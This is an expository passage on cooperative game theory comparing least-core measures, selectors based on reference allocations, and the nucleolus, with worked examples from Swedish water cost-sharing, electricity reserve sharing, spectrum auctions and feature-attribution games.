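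### Counting only the coalitions that leave one player out

The measures so far give every coalition some weight, but a group might have reason to worry only about the coalitions that contain everyone but one player. The members of such a coalition already work together and can go on doing so after pushing one person out, while two players who leave a group of ten have to build something new. This rule is also more practical, because dividing the gains among n players requires only n + 1 worths, those of the grand coalition and of the n coalitions with one player missing. For a game with 18 players, that means 19 worths instead of the 262,143 needed to cover every coalition.

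With only these coalitions to consider, the largest excess is easy to minimise. Write m_i for player i's marginal contribution, so that the others are worth v(N) − m_i. They receive v(N) − x_i, so their excess is

(v(N) − m_i) − (v(N) − x_i) = x_i − m_i.

The coalition that leaves out player i can therefore gain exactly as much as player i receives above their marginal contribution. Added up over all players, these excesses come to v(N) − Σm_j, whatever the allocation. When a set of numbers has a fixed sum, the largest is as small as possible when they are all equal. So the only solution is

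x_i = m_i + (v(N) − Σm_j)/n.

The equal allocation of non-separable contributions gives every player their marginal contribution plus an equal share of the non-separable part. This part is v(N) minus the sum of all players' marginal contributions, and it can be negative. In *Multi-Player Allocations in the Presence of Diminishing Marginal Contributions*, Leng, Luo and Liang (2020) credit the rule to Hervé Moulin's 1985 work.

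In the four-player game, the marginal contributions (2, 1, 2, 2) add up to 7. Dividing the remaining 5 equally gives each player 1.25 more, so the allocation is (3.25, 2.25, 3.25, 3.25). Any three players could gain 1.25 in total by leaving together. But players 3 and 4 now get only 6.5 between them and could earn 10 as a pair, so their excess is 3.5.

| Measure | Payments | Gain of {3, 4} from leaving | Gain of {1, 2, 3} from leaving |
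|---|---|---|---|
| Total (least core) | (t, 4 − t, 4, 4), t from 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Per member | (t, 3.5 − t, 4.25, 4.25), t from 2.25 to 4.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| In proportion | (t, 4 − t, 4, 4), t from 2.4 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | (3.25, 2.25, 3.25, 3.25) | 3.5 | 1.25 |

Leng and colleagues identify a class of games in which the smaller coalitions can be ignored. In these games, a player adds less to a coalition the more members it already has, except that a player may add less to an empty coalition than to a larger one. Such a game has a core exactly when the marginal contributions add up to at least v(N). In that case, the leave-one-out rule gives the same allocation as the nucleolus. When there is no core, (v(N) − Σm_j)/n is a lower bound on the least-core value, and equals it under a further condition.

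The three-player game belongs to this class, and the rule gives its least core, (5, 4, 3). The four-player game is outside the class because player 4 adds nothing to player 1 alone but adds 10 to players 1 and 2 together. The lower bound of 1.25 still holds for this game, since it comes from a balanced collection, but it is well below the true value of 2.

### Equal division

All of these measures let a breakaway coalition divide its earnings however its members like. But players who have just left a larger group may not be able to agree on a complicated split, and an equal one is the easiest to propose. Selten used this idea in 1972 to define the equal-division core, in which a coalition S objects to an allocation only if an equal share of its worth, v(S)/|S|, is more than each of its members now gets. The per-member measure compares this share with the members' average pay, while Selten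 compares it with the pay of the best-paid member, who would otherwise refuse to leave.

The equal-division core can contain allocations even when the core is empty. In the four-player game, (1.75, 1.75, 5, 3.5) is one.

| Coalition | Equal share | Member who would not gain |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 4 | Player 3, who has 5 |
| {3, 4} | 5 | Player 3, who has 5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3.33 | Player 3, who has 5 |
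| {1, 2, 4} | 3.33 | Player 4, who has 3.5 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 3.33 | Player 3, who has 5 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 3.67 | Player 3, who has 5 |

An equal share of the grand coalition's worth is 3, which would not help player 3 either, and the remaining coalitions are worth nothing. The coalition {1, 2, 4} could gain 3 in total by leaving, more than any coalition could gain in the least core, but it has no objection under Selten's test because equal division would lower player 4's payoff from 3.5 to 3.33.

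An allocation of this kind always exists if the grand coalition earns at least as much as any set of separate groups into which it could split. We can construct one by finding the coalition with the highest worth per member, paying each member an equal share of that worth, and repeating this with the remaining players until no one is left. We then distribute any remaining money. In any coalition that might object, the first member to be paid was chosen when all the others were still available. That member therefore received at least the coalition's worth per member and has no reason to join. In the four-player game, {3, 4} comes first with 5 each, players 1 and 2 can earn nothing by themselves, and an amount of 2 is left over. Sharing it equally between players 1 and 2 gives (1, 1, 5, 5).

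None of the allocations in the earlier table passes Selten's test. They all give players 3 and 4 less than the 5 each that the two could get by leaving. The test therefore conflicts with the least core in this game, since every allocation that keeps the largest total gain down to 2 gives the pair this objection.

Yet the test also accepts allocations that look far from stable. At (7, 0, 5, 0), player 4 gets nothing. Players 3 and 4 could earn 10 together, but an equal split would give player 3 the same 5 as now, so their coalition does not object. If player 4 instead took 4 and left 6 for player 3, both would gain. The test is convincing only if players will not or cannot make such offers. Whether they do is an empirical question, and *A positive theory of cooperative games* cites bargaining experiments with workers and firms in which the equal-division core fitted the results better than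 the core did.

### Sharing the cost of water in southern Sweden

Young and colleagues compared several measures on a real project, expanding the water supply in the Skåne region of southern Sweden. They grouped 18 municipalities into six units by geography and existing pipelines, and estimated what it would cost each of the 63 possible coalitions to meet the demand forecast for 1980. The six units would spend 108.61 million kronor if they acted separately and 83.82 million if they all worked together.

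The bills in the table are in millions of kronor. For each of the three excess measures, the researchers used the corresponding nucleolus to break ties within the least core.

| Method | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of going alone | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 |
| By population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 |
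| By water demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 |
| Shapley value (average contribution) | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 |
| Total excess | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 |
| Per-member excess | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 |
| Proportional excess | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 |

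Dividing the cost by population would charge Malmö 34.22 million for water it could supply to itself for 20.81 million. The separable costs–remaining benefits method, then standard for reservoirs in the United States, is related to the leave-one-out rule. Each unit pays its marginal cost, and the units divide the rest in proportion to what each would still save. Like the leave-one-out rule, the method does not use the costs of smaller coalitions, and it charges Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund 29.80 million together when they could supply themselves for 27.26 million. Splitting the rest equally would reduce their bill to 28.29 million, which is still too high. The Shapley value overcharges the same three by 0.43 million.

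The core is not empty here, so all three excess measures give divisions that no coalition would want to leave, but they spread the safety margin differently. With the total measure, the tightest coalitions are Ängelholm alone, the trio of Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund, and the pair of Malmö and Trelleborg. Separately, these three groups would spend 88.62 million, 4.8 million more than the joint project costs, and each saves a third of the difference, about 1.6 million. The per-member measure cuts the margin of the Malmö–Trelleborg pair to 1.16 million, because a pair needs less protection than a coalition of five. It guarantees every coalition about 0.53 million per member. The proportional measure leaves the pair only 0.6 million and guarantees every coalition about 15% more in savings than it could achieve alone.

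The choice among these three measures changes most units' bills by less than 0.7 million. Kävlinge is the exception, with a bill of 5.00, 3.94 or 3.52 million depending on the measure. The choice between an excess measure and a simple population key matters far more, since it changes Malmö's bill by over 15 million.

The per-member measure also depends on what counts as a member. In the study, the Malmö unit served 287,300 people in three municipalities and the Kävlinge unit served 26,800 people in two, but each counts as one member. Counting municipalities or residents instead would change the weights of the coalitions and could change the bills, even though the pipes and costs would stay the same. This choice does not affect the total measure as long as the same groups can leave.

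Young and colleagues found no single best method but thought the proportional nucleolus deserved serious consideration, partly because it never lowers anyone's bill when the project runs over budget. The ordinary nucleolus lowered Kävlinge's bill in that situation. The region divided the cost by population. This did not surprise the researchers, because population figures are hard to dispute and the other methods need cost estimates for coalitions that will never form.

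### Which cost of leaving fits which measure

*Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games* (Zick, Polukarov and Jennings, 2013) describes the total, proportional and per-member measures as taxes on coalitions that leave. The total measure is a lump sum, the proportional measure is a share of what the coalition earns, and the per-member measure is an amount for each member. On this reading, the choice among them depends on what leaving actually costs.

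The least core suits cases where leaving carries a fixed cost, such as the price of a single licence. The per-member measure suits a cost for each person who leaves, who may have to pay back a training grant or give up a pension. The proportional measure suits a loss that grows in proportion to what the leavers could earn together. Customers may desert their new firm, or an authority may take a percentage of its revenue. Zick and colleagues also mention that the worth of coalitions that never formed may erode with time. A one-in-five chance that the new venture collapses and earns nothing has the same effect on average as a 20% tax.

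The earlier argument for the least core then applies to each measure. If leaving costs every person the same amount, a per-member least-core allocation is stable whenever any allocation is, and it can be chosen without knowing the amount. But this holds only when the cost takes the form the measure assumes. When leaving costs a flat 2, the least-core allocation (2, 2, 4, 4) keeps everyone together. When it costs 20% of a coalition's worth, players 1 and 3 can leave, pay 1.6 and keep 6.4, which is more than the 6 they have.

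Real costs often mix these forms. Suppose leaving the four-player group costs a coalition 1 for a licence and 0.4 for each member who has to move, so a pair pays 1.8 and a trio 2.2. Every least-core allocation is then unstable, because players 3 and 4 could gain 2 before costs by leaving. Every per-member least-core allocation is also unstable, because players 1, 2 and 3 could gain 2.25. The allocation (2.5, 1.2, 4.15, 4.15) lies between the two sets and is stable, since players 3 and 4 could gain only 1.7, and the trios {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} only 2.15 each. Setting Solymosi's weights to q(S) = 1 + 0.4|S| gives a least core that is stable at these costs, and at any common multiple of them for which a stable division exists.

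## Choosing one least-core allocation by marginal contribution or by equal shares

Choosing how to measure a coalition's gain from leaving may not fully determine how the money is divided. In the four-player game, the least core leaves 4 for players 1 and 2 to share and allows a range of splits. A rule that chooses one of these splits is called a selector.

### The closest allocation to a reference

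Karaca and colleagues choose by closeness to a reference allocation, in two steps. The first step finds the smallest ε for which the strong ε-core is non-empty, but does not let ε fall below zero. Call the result ε̂. The second step takes a reference allocation r and finds the allocation x in the strong ε̂-core with the smallest squared distance from it:

minimise (x_1 − r_1)² + (x_2 − r_2)² + … + (x_n − r_n)².

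They call this rule the least-core-selecting mechanism. An unstable reference does no harm, because the second step only considers allocations that passed the first.

The answer is always unique. Suppose two different allocations x and y were both closest, each at a squared distance D from the reference. The midpoint between them also belongs to the strong ε̂-core, since it satisfies every linear condition that both x and y satisfy. Its squared distance from the reference is

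D − ¼ Σ(x_i − y_i)²,

which is less than D, so x and y could not have been closest. A closest allocation also exists, because the payments have a fixed total and no player can get less than v(i) − ε̂.

If the core is empty, ε* is positive, so the limit at zero has no effect and the rule returns a least-core allocation. If the core is non-empty, ε* is zero or negative, so the first step stops at zero and the second step searches the whole core. The result is then stable but may lie outside the least core, despite the rule's name.

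Because the selected allocation is unique, interchangeable players also get the same payment, as long as their reference payments are equal. Swapping their payments in the selected allocation would give another least-core allocation at the same distance from the reference, so the two allocations must be identical. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 6 together and player 3 adds nothing. The least core includes (6, 0, 0), but the selector returns (3, 3, 0) whether the reference is marginal contributions or equal shares.

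### What each reference rewards

Dividing gains by marginal contribution rewards players for what the group would lose without them. If a player receives exactly that amount, the others keep what they could have earned together without the player. Paying the player more leaves the others worse off than they would have been without the player, and paying less leaves them better off.

One weakness of this approach is that it considers the loss of only one player at a time. In the four-player game, players 1, 3 and 4 each contribute 2, which suggests that they are equally important. Yet if players 3 and 4 both left, players 1 and 2 would earn nothing. Players 3 and 4 have low marginal contributions because each can largely replace the other. Marginal contributions also rarely add up to the available total, so they cannot serve as payments without adjustment.

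Equal shares treat the players as partners who must each consent to the agreement. They always add up to v(N) and can be computed without information about smaller coalitions. Karaca and colleagues describe this reference as giving every area equal importance. Its weakness is that it gives a player who adds nothing as much as one the group cannot do without.

This weakness does less harm in a reference than in a final division. If a fifth player who adds nothing joined the four-player game, their equal share would be 2.4, but the selector would give them nothing, because the least core gives zero to such players when the core is empty. The stability conditions already distinguish players who can threaten to leave from those who cannot, and the reference only determines the choice among allocations that satisfy those conditions.

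### Equal shares and the smallest sum of squares

Because every allocation adds up to v(N), changing all the reference payments by the same amount does not affect the result. If we add a to each of them, the squared distance becomes

Σ(x_i − r_i − a)² = Σ(x_i − r_i)² − 2a(v(N) − Σr_i) + na².

The last two terms are the same for every allocation, so the closest allocation stays the same.

When every r_i is zero and a is v(N)/n, the left side is the squared distance from equal shares, and the first term on the right is Σx_i², the sum of the squared payments. The equal-shares selector therefore picks the allocation with the smallest sum of squares, and so the smallest norm, which is the square root of that sum.

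Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, use this smallest-norm allocation, which they call the egalitarian least core, to divide credit for a machine-learning model's performance among its data points or input features. Their linear program constrains the grand coalition as well as the smaller ones, so ε cannot be negative. Their rule is therefore the same as the equal-shares selector even when the core is non-empty.

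They introduce the smallest norm to break ties, so that they can compare the least core with the Shapley value. They note that the resulting allocation satisfies three of the four axioms that define the Shapley value: the payments add up to the total, interchangeable players receive the same amount, and players who add nothing receive nothing. The missing axiom is linearity, which requires the payments in the sum of two games to equal the sum of the payments in each. The identity above shows that a smallest-norm rule favours equal payments, although it may look neutral.

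By the same identity, the marginal-contribution selector would return the same result if its reference were the leave-one-out allocation, which in the four-player game adds 1.25 to each of the contributions (2, 1, 2, 2). This reference divides the whole 12, as the equal-shares reference does, but it first gives each player their contribution and then divides only the remaining 5 equally.

### The four-player game

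The least-core allocations have the form (t, 4 − t, 4, 4) with t from 2 to 4. The squared distance from the marginal contributions (2, 1, 2, 2) is

(t − 2)² + (3 − t)² + 8,

which is smallest at t = 2.5. The selected allocation is (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4), and players 1 and 2 each receive 0.5 more than they contribute. The squared distance from the equal shares (3, 3, 3, 3) is

(t − 3)² + (1 − t)² + 2,

which is smallest at t = 2, so the selected allocation is (2, 2, 4, 4).

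Using equal shares instead of marginal contributions as the reference moves 0.5 from player 1 to player 2 and does not affect players 3 and 4. The pair {1, 3} could gain 2 by rejecting the resulting allocation, (2, 2, 4, 4), compared with 1.5 by rejecting (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4). With equal shares as the reference, four coalitions have the largest excess instead of three.

The same calculation works for other measures of the gain from leaving.

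| Measure | Closest to marginal contributions | Closest to equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Total (least core) | (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4) | (2, 2, 4, 4) |
| In proportion | (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4) | (2.4, 1.6, 4, 4) |
| Per member | (2.25, 1.25, 4.25, 4.25) | (2.25, 1.25, 4.25, 4.25) |

Under the per-member measure, marginal contributions and equal shares lead to the same allocation. Players 1 and 2 have 3.5 to share, and player 1 must get at least 2.25 to keep the gain of {1, 3} within the limit. Marginal contributions give player 1 exactly 2.25. Equal shares would be 1.75 each, but the limit raises player 1's payment to 2.25.

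The first of these payments falls exactly on the limit, but the two references would also agree if {1, 3} were worth more. At any worth from 8 to 10, the limit is at least as high as the payment either reference would lead to. If the pair were worth 7.9, the limit would fall to 2.15 and the references would differ by 0.1.

For player 2, the choice of measure can matter more than the choice of reference. Changing the reference lowers player 2's payoff by at most 0.5. Switching from the total to the per-member measure lowers it by 0.25 when the reference is marginal contributions and by 0.75 when the reference is equal shares.

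### Three electricity areas with a stable division

Karaca and colleagues apply the selector to their example with three electricity areas. Most of the saving comes from avoiding power cuts. In one of their two wind scenarios, operators who cannot share reserves must cut off 9 MW of demand, at an assumed cost of €1,000 per megawatt-hour.

Nothing is saved without area 2, so its marginal contribution is the whole expected saving of €4,633.1. Area 3 contributes €172.6. Areas 2 and 3 would save €826.8 without area 1, so area 1 contributes €3,806.3. The three contributions add up to €8,612.0, almost twice the saving available to divide.

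An equal cut of about €1,326 to each marginal contribution would give the closest allocation, but it would make area 3's payment negative, which is outside the core. Area 3 therefore gets zero, and areas 1 and 2 share the whole saving, each receiving about €1,903 less than its contribution. If the reference is equal shares instead, the target is €1,544 per area. Area 3 can get no more than its contribution of €172.6, so the other two areas split the remaining €4,460.5 equally.

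| Payments in euros | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions | 3,806 | 4,633 | 173 |
| Closest core allocation to them | 1,903 | 2,730 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 1,544 | 1,544 | 1,544 |
| Closest core allocation to them | 2,230 | 2,230 | 173 |

In this example, whether area 3 gains anything by joining depends on the reference. With marginal contributions as the reference, area 3 receives nothing even though it adds €172.6 to the total, an odd result for a rule meant to reward contribution. Area 3 also gets nothing in either wind scenario when Karaca and colleagues divide the savings after the wind is known. Areas 1 and 2 get fixed shares of about 41% and 59%, which come to €628.5 and €901.5 in one scenario and €3,815.2 and €5,472.6 in the other. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (Karaca, 2020) applies the same percentages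 to a wind outcome missing from the original forecast, and area 3 again gets nothing.

The zero comes from how the selector measures distance. Squared distance treats a €100 shortfall the same for an area that contributes €173 as for one that contributes €4,633. If we divide each squared difference by the area's contribution, all three areas take the same percentage cut of about 46%. They receive €2,048, €2,493 and €93, which is also a core allocation. The reference is still the marginal contributions, but area 3 now has a reason to take part. Using the selector therefore requires choosing a distance measure as well as a reference.

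### Electricity areas without a stable division

In the version of the example with an empty core, the selected allocation equals the nucleolus, and the largest gain from leaving is €924.9. Under the Shapley value, it is €2,752.0, about three times as much.

The least core here is a single point, so the match with the nucleolus doesn't support either reference. The comparison with the Shapley value is more informative. The three pairs' payments always add up to twice the total saving, so their excesses, the amounts they would gain by leaving, have the same sum under every division. At the least-core allocation, each pair has an excess of €924.9, which makes the sum €2,774.7. Under the Shapley value, one pair has an excess of €2,752.0 and the other two have €22.7 between them. If leaving costs a fixed €1,000, the areas stay together at the least-core allocation but not under the Shapley value.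 If it costs €500, they stay together under neither, and all three pairs have a reason to leave at the least-core allocation, compared with one under the Shapley value.

Karaca and colleagues also study a six-area system, where the least core may contain more than one allocation. They find that the core is empty when wind power meets 15% or 22.5% of demand in area 1, but not at the original level of 30%. An ordinary change in the generating mix can therefore empty the core. The study charts area 1's payments at each level but does not report the largest excess, so we cannot tell from these cases how much the least core improves on other divisions in a larger system.

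### Any measure of fairness: the Fair Least Core

*Fair Least Core* (Fioriti, Bigi and colleagues, 2024) generalises the selector for energy communities, which are groups of households, firms and public bodies that share locally produced electricity. Its rule picks the least-core allocation with the highest value of a fairness function f, which can be any strictly concave function of the payments. Strict concavity means that the midpoint between two different allocations has a higher value of f than the average of the two, so by the same argument as before, two allocations cannot tie for the highest value.

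One such function is minus the squared distance from equal shares, which gives the allocation the researchers call the Variance Least Core. They suggest that f could also reflect social goals, such as reducing energy poverty.

In the four-player game, this freedom makes no difference as long as f treats players 1 and 2 alike. Swapping their payments in (t, 4 − t, 4, 4) then leaves the value of f unchanged, so f, being strictly concave, has its maximum at t = 2. To select (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4) instead, f would have to depend on something that distinguishes the two players, such as their marginal contributions.

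Unlike the rule of Karaca and colleagues, the Fair Least Core allows ε to be negative. When the core is non-empty, it therefore first gives every coalition the widest possible margin and only then applies the fairness criterion. In the first electricity example, areas 1 and 2 can earn €4,460.5 together and area 3 can earn nothing alone, which leaves €172.6 as margin for the two sides. The least core divides this equally, so area 3 receives €86.3 whichever reference is used. The other two areas get €1,860 and €2,687 with marginal contributions as the reference, and €2,273 each with equal shares.

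Which version is better depends on how much the group trusts its figures. If the coalition worths are exact and joining costs nothing, every core allocation keeps the group together, and searching the whole core leaves more room for fairness. But the two core allocations selected in this example have no margin for error. At one, area 3 is no better off than if it stayed out, and at the other, areas 1 and 2 would do just as well without area 3. In either case, a small administrative cost could break up the group. The least core protects both sides equally but gives the reference less influence on the result.

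Fioriti and colleagues also show that a group needs some selector if others are to reproduce its results. They computed allocations for communities of 10 and 20 members using two methods. When they asked for any least-core allocation, the methods returned very different payments with a similar largest excess. When they asked for the Variance Least Core, the payments were almost identical. In communities with several copies of each type of member, the copies also received practically the same amount.

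The players in these communities include an aggregator, a company that coordinates the members' investments and electricity use. The researchers reject simple equal-surplus rules because those rules ignore the aggregator's special role. Using equal shares as the reference in the Variance Least Core is consistent with this, because the least core already accounts for how little the members could gain without the aggregator.

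### Reference points in auctions

Auction designers had used the same approach earlier. Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a rule for European spectrum auctions that picks the core point with the smallest sum of squared deviations from a reference point. Bidders in these auctions can bid on packages of items. The core is never empty because the seller is indispensable, so designers only have to choose among stable outcomes.

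The usual reference is the set of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, under which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because that winner takes part. Suppose one bidder offers 10 for two licences together, a second offers 8 for licence A alone, and a third offers 4 for licence B alone. The second and third bidders win because their offers total 12, which is more than 10. Without the second bidder, the first would win both licences, and the other bidders would get a total value of 10. With the second bidder, they get only the third bidder's 4, so the second pays 10 − 4 = 6. Similarly, the third pays 10 − 8 = 2.

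These payments add up to 8, so the seller and the first bidder could do better by trading at a price between 8 and 10. To prevent this, the winners must pay at least 10 in total. The payments closest to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments that meet this requirement are 7 and 3, which leave each winner with a gain of 1. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, a winner's gain equals their marginal contribution, which is 2 for each winner. Choosing the payments closest to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments therefore also brings the winners' gains as close as possible to their marginal contributions.

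Bünz, Lubin and Seuken (2022), in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, report that Day and Cramton also tried a reference of zero for every bidder and found that it favoured those with higher values. In the example, the winners' total payment is fixed at 10, so a zero reference makes their payments as equal as possible. The third bidder will pay no more than 4, so the other winner pays 6 and gains 2, while the third bidder gains nothing. The calculation that equalises gains in a cooperative game makes them less equal here because it is applied to payments instead.

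The main argument for using Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments as the reference in an auction is that bidders who make exactly these payments have no reason to misstate their values. This argument does not apply to the electricity areas, because Karaca and colleagues assume that the operators do not act strategically. Even in auctions, it is weaker than it appears, because according to Bünz and colleagues, bidding under the usual rule, which sets payments as close as possible to the reference, can be far from truthful in equilibrium.

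Bünz and colleagues compared 366 rules with different references and bidder weights. They found 20 that beat the usual rule on average in efficiency, incentives and revenue across 29 versions of a small auction, and seven of these beat it on all three in every version. No single reference was best, because each one's performance depended on the weights used with it. Auctions in Australia and Canada have already used weighted rules, with weights based on reserve prices. An auction designer can compare references by their effect on revenue or efficiency, but a group dividing a fixed sum can't, because the total is the same whichever reference it uses.

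### A fairness judgment from outside

The argument for the least core gives no reason to prefer (2, 2, 4, 4) to (4, 0, 4, 4), because both hold the group together at the same fixed costs of leaving. A critic can therefore object that the selector makes a disputed view of fairness look like a consequence of stability.

Players can disagree about what should be equal, as well as about whether to use contribution or equality. Suppose player 2 in the four-player game has a separate income of 10, and the worth of every coalition containing player 2 now includes it. Like the salary in the three-player game, this income changes nobody's gain from leaving, but the equal-shares selector now returns (4, 10, 4, 4). Player 2 keeps only the separate income, and player 1 gets the 2 that player 2 used to get from the joint earnings. With marginal contributions as the reference, player 2 still receives 1.5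 from the joint earnings.

Partners who want their total incomes as equal as possible might welcome the first result. Those who only want to share the gains from cooperation equally need a different reference, which pays each player what they could earn alone plus an equal share of the rest. With this reference, player 2 would again get 2 on top of the separate income. This problem does not arise in the four-player game or the electricity study, because single players there earn nothing alone.

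The critic is right that the selector depends on a fairness judgment, but leaving out the reference would not remove the need for that judgment, because the group must still pay each player a specific amount. As the energy-community results show, that amount could then depend on the method used to compute it. An explicit reference at least lets the players see and dispute the reason for their payments.

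Stability also limits how much the choice of reference can affect payments. In the four-player game, every least-core allocation gives player 3 exactly 4 and player 2 at most 2. More generally, the closest points in a convex set to two references are never farther apart than the references, so a disagreement over the reference cannot lead to a larger disagreement over payments. Here, the two references are about 0.87 apart once both add up to 12, and the selected allocations are about 0.71 apart.

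Karaca and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the regulator or to a consensus among the areas. Consensus will be difficult once the areas know the figures, because the total is fixed, so any change in the reference that helps one area must hurt another. In their first example, areas 1 and 3 do better with equal shares, and area 2 does better with marginal contributions. A vote would favour equal shares by two to one, but it would show only which areas stand to gain. The areas are more likely to agree on a principle if they choose the reference before anyone has estimated the savings.

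A regulator could also take the reference from a rule that people already accept, such as the division by population in the Swedish water project. That rule overcharges Malmö when it sets the bills directly. If the population-based bills had served only as the reference, the selector would have returned the closest bills in the core, and Malmö would have paid no more than it would cost to supply itself.

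## The nucleolus: letting the remaining complaints choose

A reference allocation brings a view of fairness into the game from outside. *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (Schmeidler, 1969) introduced the nucleolus, which needs no reference because it uses the excesses a second time. Among the allocations that minimize the largest excess, it keeps those with the smallest second-largest excess, then those with the smallest third-largest, and so on until one allocation is left.

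At every least-core allocation (t, 4 − t, 4, 4) of the four-player game, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4} have an excess of 2. The next complaints come from {1, 3}, whose excess is 4 − t, and {2, 3, 4}, whose excess is t − 2. Raising t lowers the first excess and raises the second by the same amount, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at t = 3. The nucleolus is therefore (3, 1, 4, 4), where both excesses are 1.

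| Allocation | Selected by | Six largest excesses |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 4, 4) | Closeness to equal shares | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4) | Closeness to marginal contributions | 2, 2, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| (3, 1, 4, 4) | Nucleolus | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 |

The first difference between the two lists of complaints decides which allocation is better, and here the lists first differ in fourth place. The nucleolus gives player 1 more than either of the two references would, so it is not a compromise between them.

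### One linear program after another

The first step is the linear program for the least core. Each later round holds some coalitions at the excesses they have already reached and minimises the largest excess θ among the rest:

minimise θ
subject to x(N) = v(N),
v(S) − x(S) = the level already set, for every coalition S held in an earlier round,
and v(S) − x(S) ≤ θ for every other coalition S except N.

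Deciding which coalitions to hold requires care. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) hold a coalition only if its excess equals θ at every solution of the current program. A solver returns just one solution, and a coalition's excess may equal θ there but not at others. In the four-player game, the solver might return (2, 2, 4, 4), where {1, 3} also has an excess of 2. Holding the pair at that level would end the procedure with the wrong answer. To avoid this, the researchers find each coalition's lowest excess across all solutions. For {1, 3} the lowest is 0, at (4, 0, 4, 4), so the pair stays free.

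Every round adds at least one coalition to those held. If each free coalition instead had some solution at which its excess was below θ, all their excesses would be below θ at the average of these solutions, so θ would not have been the minimum. The procedure also cannot stop while two allocations remain, because they would give some player different amounts, and the coalition of that player alone would still be free.

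*The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games* (2026) describes a faster version by Michael Maschler, which also sets aside any coalition whose total payment can no longer change. For example, players 1 and 2 get 4 between them everywhere in the least core, so later rounds can ignore that pair. Each round then removes at least one dimension from the set of remaining allocations. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) notes that at most n rounds are enough, and the four-player game takes two.

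### Checking a proposed division

Players can check a proposed nucleolus without repeating the whole calculation. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) describes a test that Elon Kohlberg published in 1971. Players list the coalitions from the highest excess to the lowest. The allocation is the nucleolus exactly when, wherever they cut the list between two different excesses, the coalitions above the cut have balanced weights that are all positive.

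At (3, 1, 4, 4), the first cut leaves {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4}, which balance with a weight of 1/2 each. The second cut adds {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. A weight of 1/2 for {1, 2, 4} and 1/4 for each of the other four coalitions gives every player a total of 1. We don't need to check the remaining cuts, because the payments to these five coalitions already determine each player's payment.

At (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4), the second cut adds only {1, 3}. The first three coalitions include players 1 and 2 equally, so any positive weight on {1, 3} would give player 1 a higher total than player 2. The test fails because moving money from player 2 to player 1 would still reduce {1, 3}'s complaint.

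Five of the 14 coalitions are thus enough to determine the nucleolus of the four-player game. *TU-games with utilities* cites a general result that 2n − 2 coalitions are always enough for n players, which is six for four players, but finding the right ones is not easy.

### Consistency as an argument for the nucleolus

The least core of the full game included (2, 2, 4, 4), but when players 1 and 2 renegotiated with players 3 and 4 still available for hire at 4 each, the least core gave players 1 and 2 payments of 3 and 1, the same amounts that the nucleolus gives them in the full game. This kind of renegotiation never changes the nucleolus's payments, so the nucleolus has the consistency that the least core lacks.

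According to Iñarra and colleagues, Arkady Sobolev proved in 1975 that the nucleolus is the only rule that is consistent, always selects exactly one allocation, ignores the players' names, and adjusts correctly for changes of currency and for separate incomes. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (2025) adds the condition that the supply of potential players must be infinite.

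Both reference-based selectors must therefore violate at least one condition on the list. The equal-shares selector does not adjust correctly for separate incomes, since player 2's extra 10 reduced that player's share of the joint earnings to zero. The marginal-contribution selector handles incomes correctly but is not consistent. It gives players 1 and 2 payments of 2.5 and 1.5 in the full game, but 3 and 1 if they divide their combined 4 again.

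The theorem is only as persuasive as its version of consistency, in which anyone can hire the settled players at their agreed pay. Under Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's version, similar axioms lead to the Shapley value. Someone who doubts that players 3 and 4 would work for whoever pays them 4 has little reason to accept the nucleolus on these grounds.

### Six players, two of them harmful

Kera and colleagues compare selectors in games that divide credit for a machine-learning model's performance, so the payments are scores instead of money. They are interested in contextual distractors, a term used in *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026). In these games, contextual distractors are players that help a little in most coalitions but do great harm in a few valuable ones.

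The example has four useful players, who add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition, and two distractors, who add 5 each. A coalition earns a bonus of 60 if it contains all four useful players and no distractor. The useful players can therefore earn 100 without the distractors, while all six together earn only 50.

| Player | Shapley value | Solver's arbitrary choice | Minimum norm | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
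| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| First distractor | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Second distractor | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest excess | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

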